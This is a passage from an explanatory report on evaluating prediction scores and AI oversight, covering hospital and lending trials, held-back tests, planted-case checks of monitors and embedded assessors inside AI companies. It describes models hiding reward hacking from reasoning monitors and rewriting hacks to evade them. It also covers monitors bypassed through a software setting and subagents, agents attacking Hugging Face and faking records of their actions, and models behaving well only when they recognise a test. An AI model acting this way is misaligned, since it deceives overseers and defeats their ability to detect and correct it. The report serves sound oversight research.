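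Institutions may not need months of experiments, which few could afford. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* repeats the cost estimates using only one week of incentives per person, as a lender might have if customers applied only once. The results were almost identical. When survey answers replaced the measured costs, the model predicted that the resulting income rule would have an error of $3.64 once people knew the formula, compared with $3.59 using measured costs and $3.88 for the standard rule. The researchers did not test the survey-based rule on participants.

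The method can also work when people have adapted to a score already in use. However, the institution still has to vary the rule at random, and the estimates depend more on the assumed model of behaviour.

### The case against withholding scores

Hiding a useful score can hurt people. In the hospital example, staff might have prevented about 300 complications among the 5,000 patients whose scores they didn't see. A doctor could reasonably ask why those patients should risk complications for a better estimate.

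But the hospital didn't know about the benefit until it ran the trial. If the score had been like the one in the radiotherapy example, patients whose scores stayed hidden would have been better off. Wisconsin ran its warning system for more than ten years without learning whether it helped, so pupils were exposed to whatever risks it carried, and later pupils didn't benefit from a clear answer. Chicago's police also lost the chance to learn whether their list helped when they refused to choose people for it at random.

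A hospital can also make the trial smaller. If it hid 1,000 scores instead of 5,000, about 60 patients would have avoidable complications, and the standard error would be 1.3 points, still small enough to detect a six-point effect easily. An independent committee could stop the trial early if one group was clearly doing worse. If a hospital can't train all its staff at once, it can introduce the score to them in random order without adding to the overall delay.

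The objection to withholding a score is much stronger once good evidence shows that the score saves lives. Hospitals should then stop withholding it and compare different ways of using it, such as setting the threshold for action at a risk of 18% or 22%. Approving loans at random may instead harm the people who receive them, since a borrower who defaults may be worse off than one who never got the loan. A lender could limit the harm by keeping these loans small and not pursuing borrowers who default.

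### Testing AI models without teaching to the test

AI developers have a problem that hospitals don't, because a model may learn the test itself.

A held-back test is one a developer never uses to train a model or choose between versions. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true pass rate of 80%, and picks the one that does best on a 100-question test. The winner will score about 87% on that test because of luck. Its expected score on a held-back test is 80%, so the gap between the two scores measures the effect of the selection. If the developer then uses the held-back test to choose the next version, selection will bias that test's scores too.

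Researchers have tried held-back tests more for abilities than for alignment. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a widely used public test. Some models scored noticeably worse on the new problems, but the most advanced models of the time scored about the same. A held-back alignment test would detect a model that had learned particular questions, but it would miss one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, unless the new test also looked like ordinary use.

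Some test writers add a marker, a unique string of characters, to their tests so that developers can find the text and keep it out of training data. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, has such a marker, but it works only if developers filter for it. OpenAI said in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training data, so it left the test out of its results. A marker is also lost when someone paraphrases the test in a news article or forum post.

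Planting known cases of misbehaviour lets staff measure a monitor's detection rate separately from its alarms. In the example where alarms fell from 100 to 20 per million actions, staff could plant 200 such cases. If the monitor caught 180, its detection rate would still be 90%, and there would be about 22 real cases per million actions. If it caught 36, the rate would have fallen to 18%, and there would be about 111. With only 200 planted cases, the true figure in the second scenario could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 158, but that whole range is well above 22.

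This works only if planted cases are about as hard for the monitor to detect as real ones. Anthropic used planted cases when it tested its training monitor on known reward hacks, and the monitor reliably caught about 90%. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder version, in which a model repeatedly rewrote the hacks after reading the monitor's reasoning. Around 40% then fell below the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic considers this version unrealistically difficult because it doesn't train models against the monitor. The true detection rate for a new model's behaviour could be higher or lower than in either test.

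Developers can also train two copies of a model from the same starting point, use a grader's or monitor's verdicts in only one of the runs, and then judge both copies with a measure that neither run used. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison with a coding model. When they penalised the model for reasoning that a monitor flagged, it kept cheating but largely stopped revealing this in its reasoning, so the monitor's flags alone would have made the training look successful.

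Paired runs take twice as much compute as a single run, which is probably why researchers have mostly used them on smaller models or short stretches of training. The two runs in a pair can also differ by chance, so a convincing result needs several pairs.

### Assessors inside AI companies

An outside evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model can't check whether the developer used a test to select the model or a monitor's flags to train it. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access to its staff, systems and documents.

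METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer's internal systems in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the monitors that Anthropic uses on its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing one software setting could disguise the source of an agent's activity, making it much less likely to be monitored. The monitors also missed the work of "subagents", helpers that an agent launches to do part of a task. Simple attempts to trick the monitors reliably worked.

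These gaps reduce the share of misbehaviour that a monitor detects. If it detects 90% of the misbehaviour it reads but covers only half of all activity, it detects 45% overall. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

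METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating that attack. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. They could not question the model involved. The transcripts lacked about 10% of the agents' activity, and in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their actions.

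Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, have since committed to hosting embedded assessors, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis. Charnock and colleagues want the assessors to publish detailed reports at least every three months, and would let companies redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

Embedded assessors can influence what they measure too. Staff may be more careful while assessors are present, and a company that fixes every gap the assessors find will do better when they repeat the same tests. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, partly because monitoring systems change so quickly that findings go out of date. Assessors could also keep some tests secret and, if the company allows it, make unannounced checks.

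### What the rules require

No major set of rules generally requires an institution to compare cases with and without its score. The closest is the feedback-loop clause in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must limit the influence of biased outputs on later inputs and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The clause will apply to credit scores from 2 December 2027. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that the high-risk rules also cover systems that set prices for life and health insurance.

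The clause has two gaps. First, a bank that replaces a fixed model every January could argue that the model doesn't keep learning, although each new version is trained on loans that the old one influenced. Second, the clause is about biased outputs, and a self-fulfilling score can look perfectly calibrated, so a developer could probably comply by checking for bias without estimating the score's effect.

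On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The new version, SR 26-2, mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is not enforceable in itself, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls on banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, and to consider recalibrating or rebuilding the model if the two differ too much. The guidance doesn't address whether the model itself caused the difference. A bank that applied it mechanically to a score like the hospital's would see 14% where the model predicted 20%, and might lower a prediction that was helping. The guidance does advise banks to consider risks from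 several models that share data or assumptions, but only within a single bank.

EU law requires makers of medical devices to collect data on safety and performance throughout a device's life. In the United States, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for updating an AI model in advance. These rules are more likely to reveal a malfunction than a harmful self-fulfilling score, because each death looks like a correct prediction. Some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device under US law, so a hospital that uses it may have to set up its own comparison.
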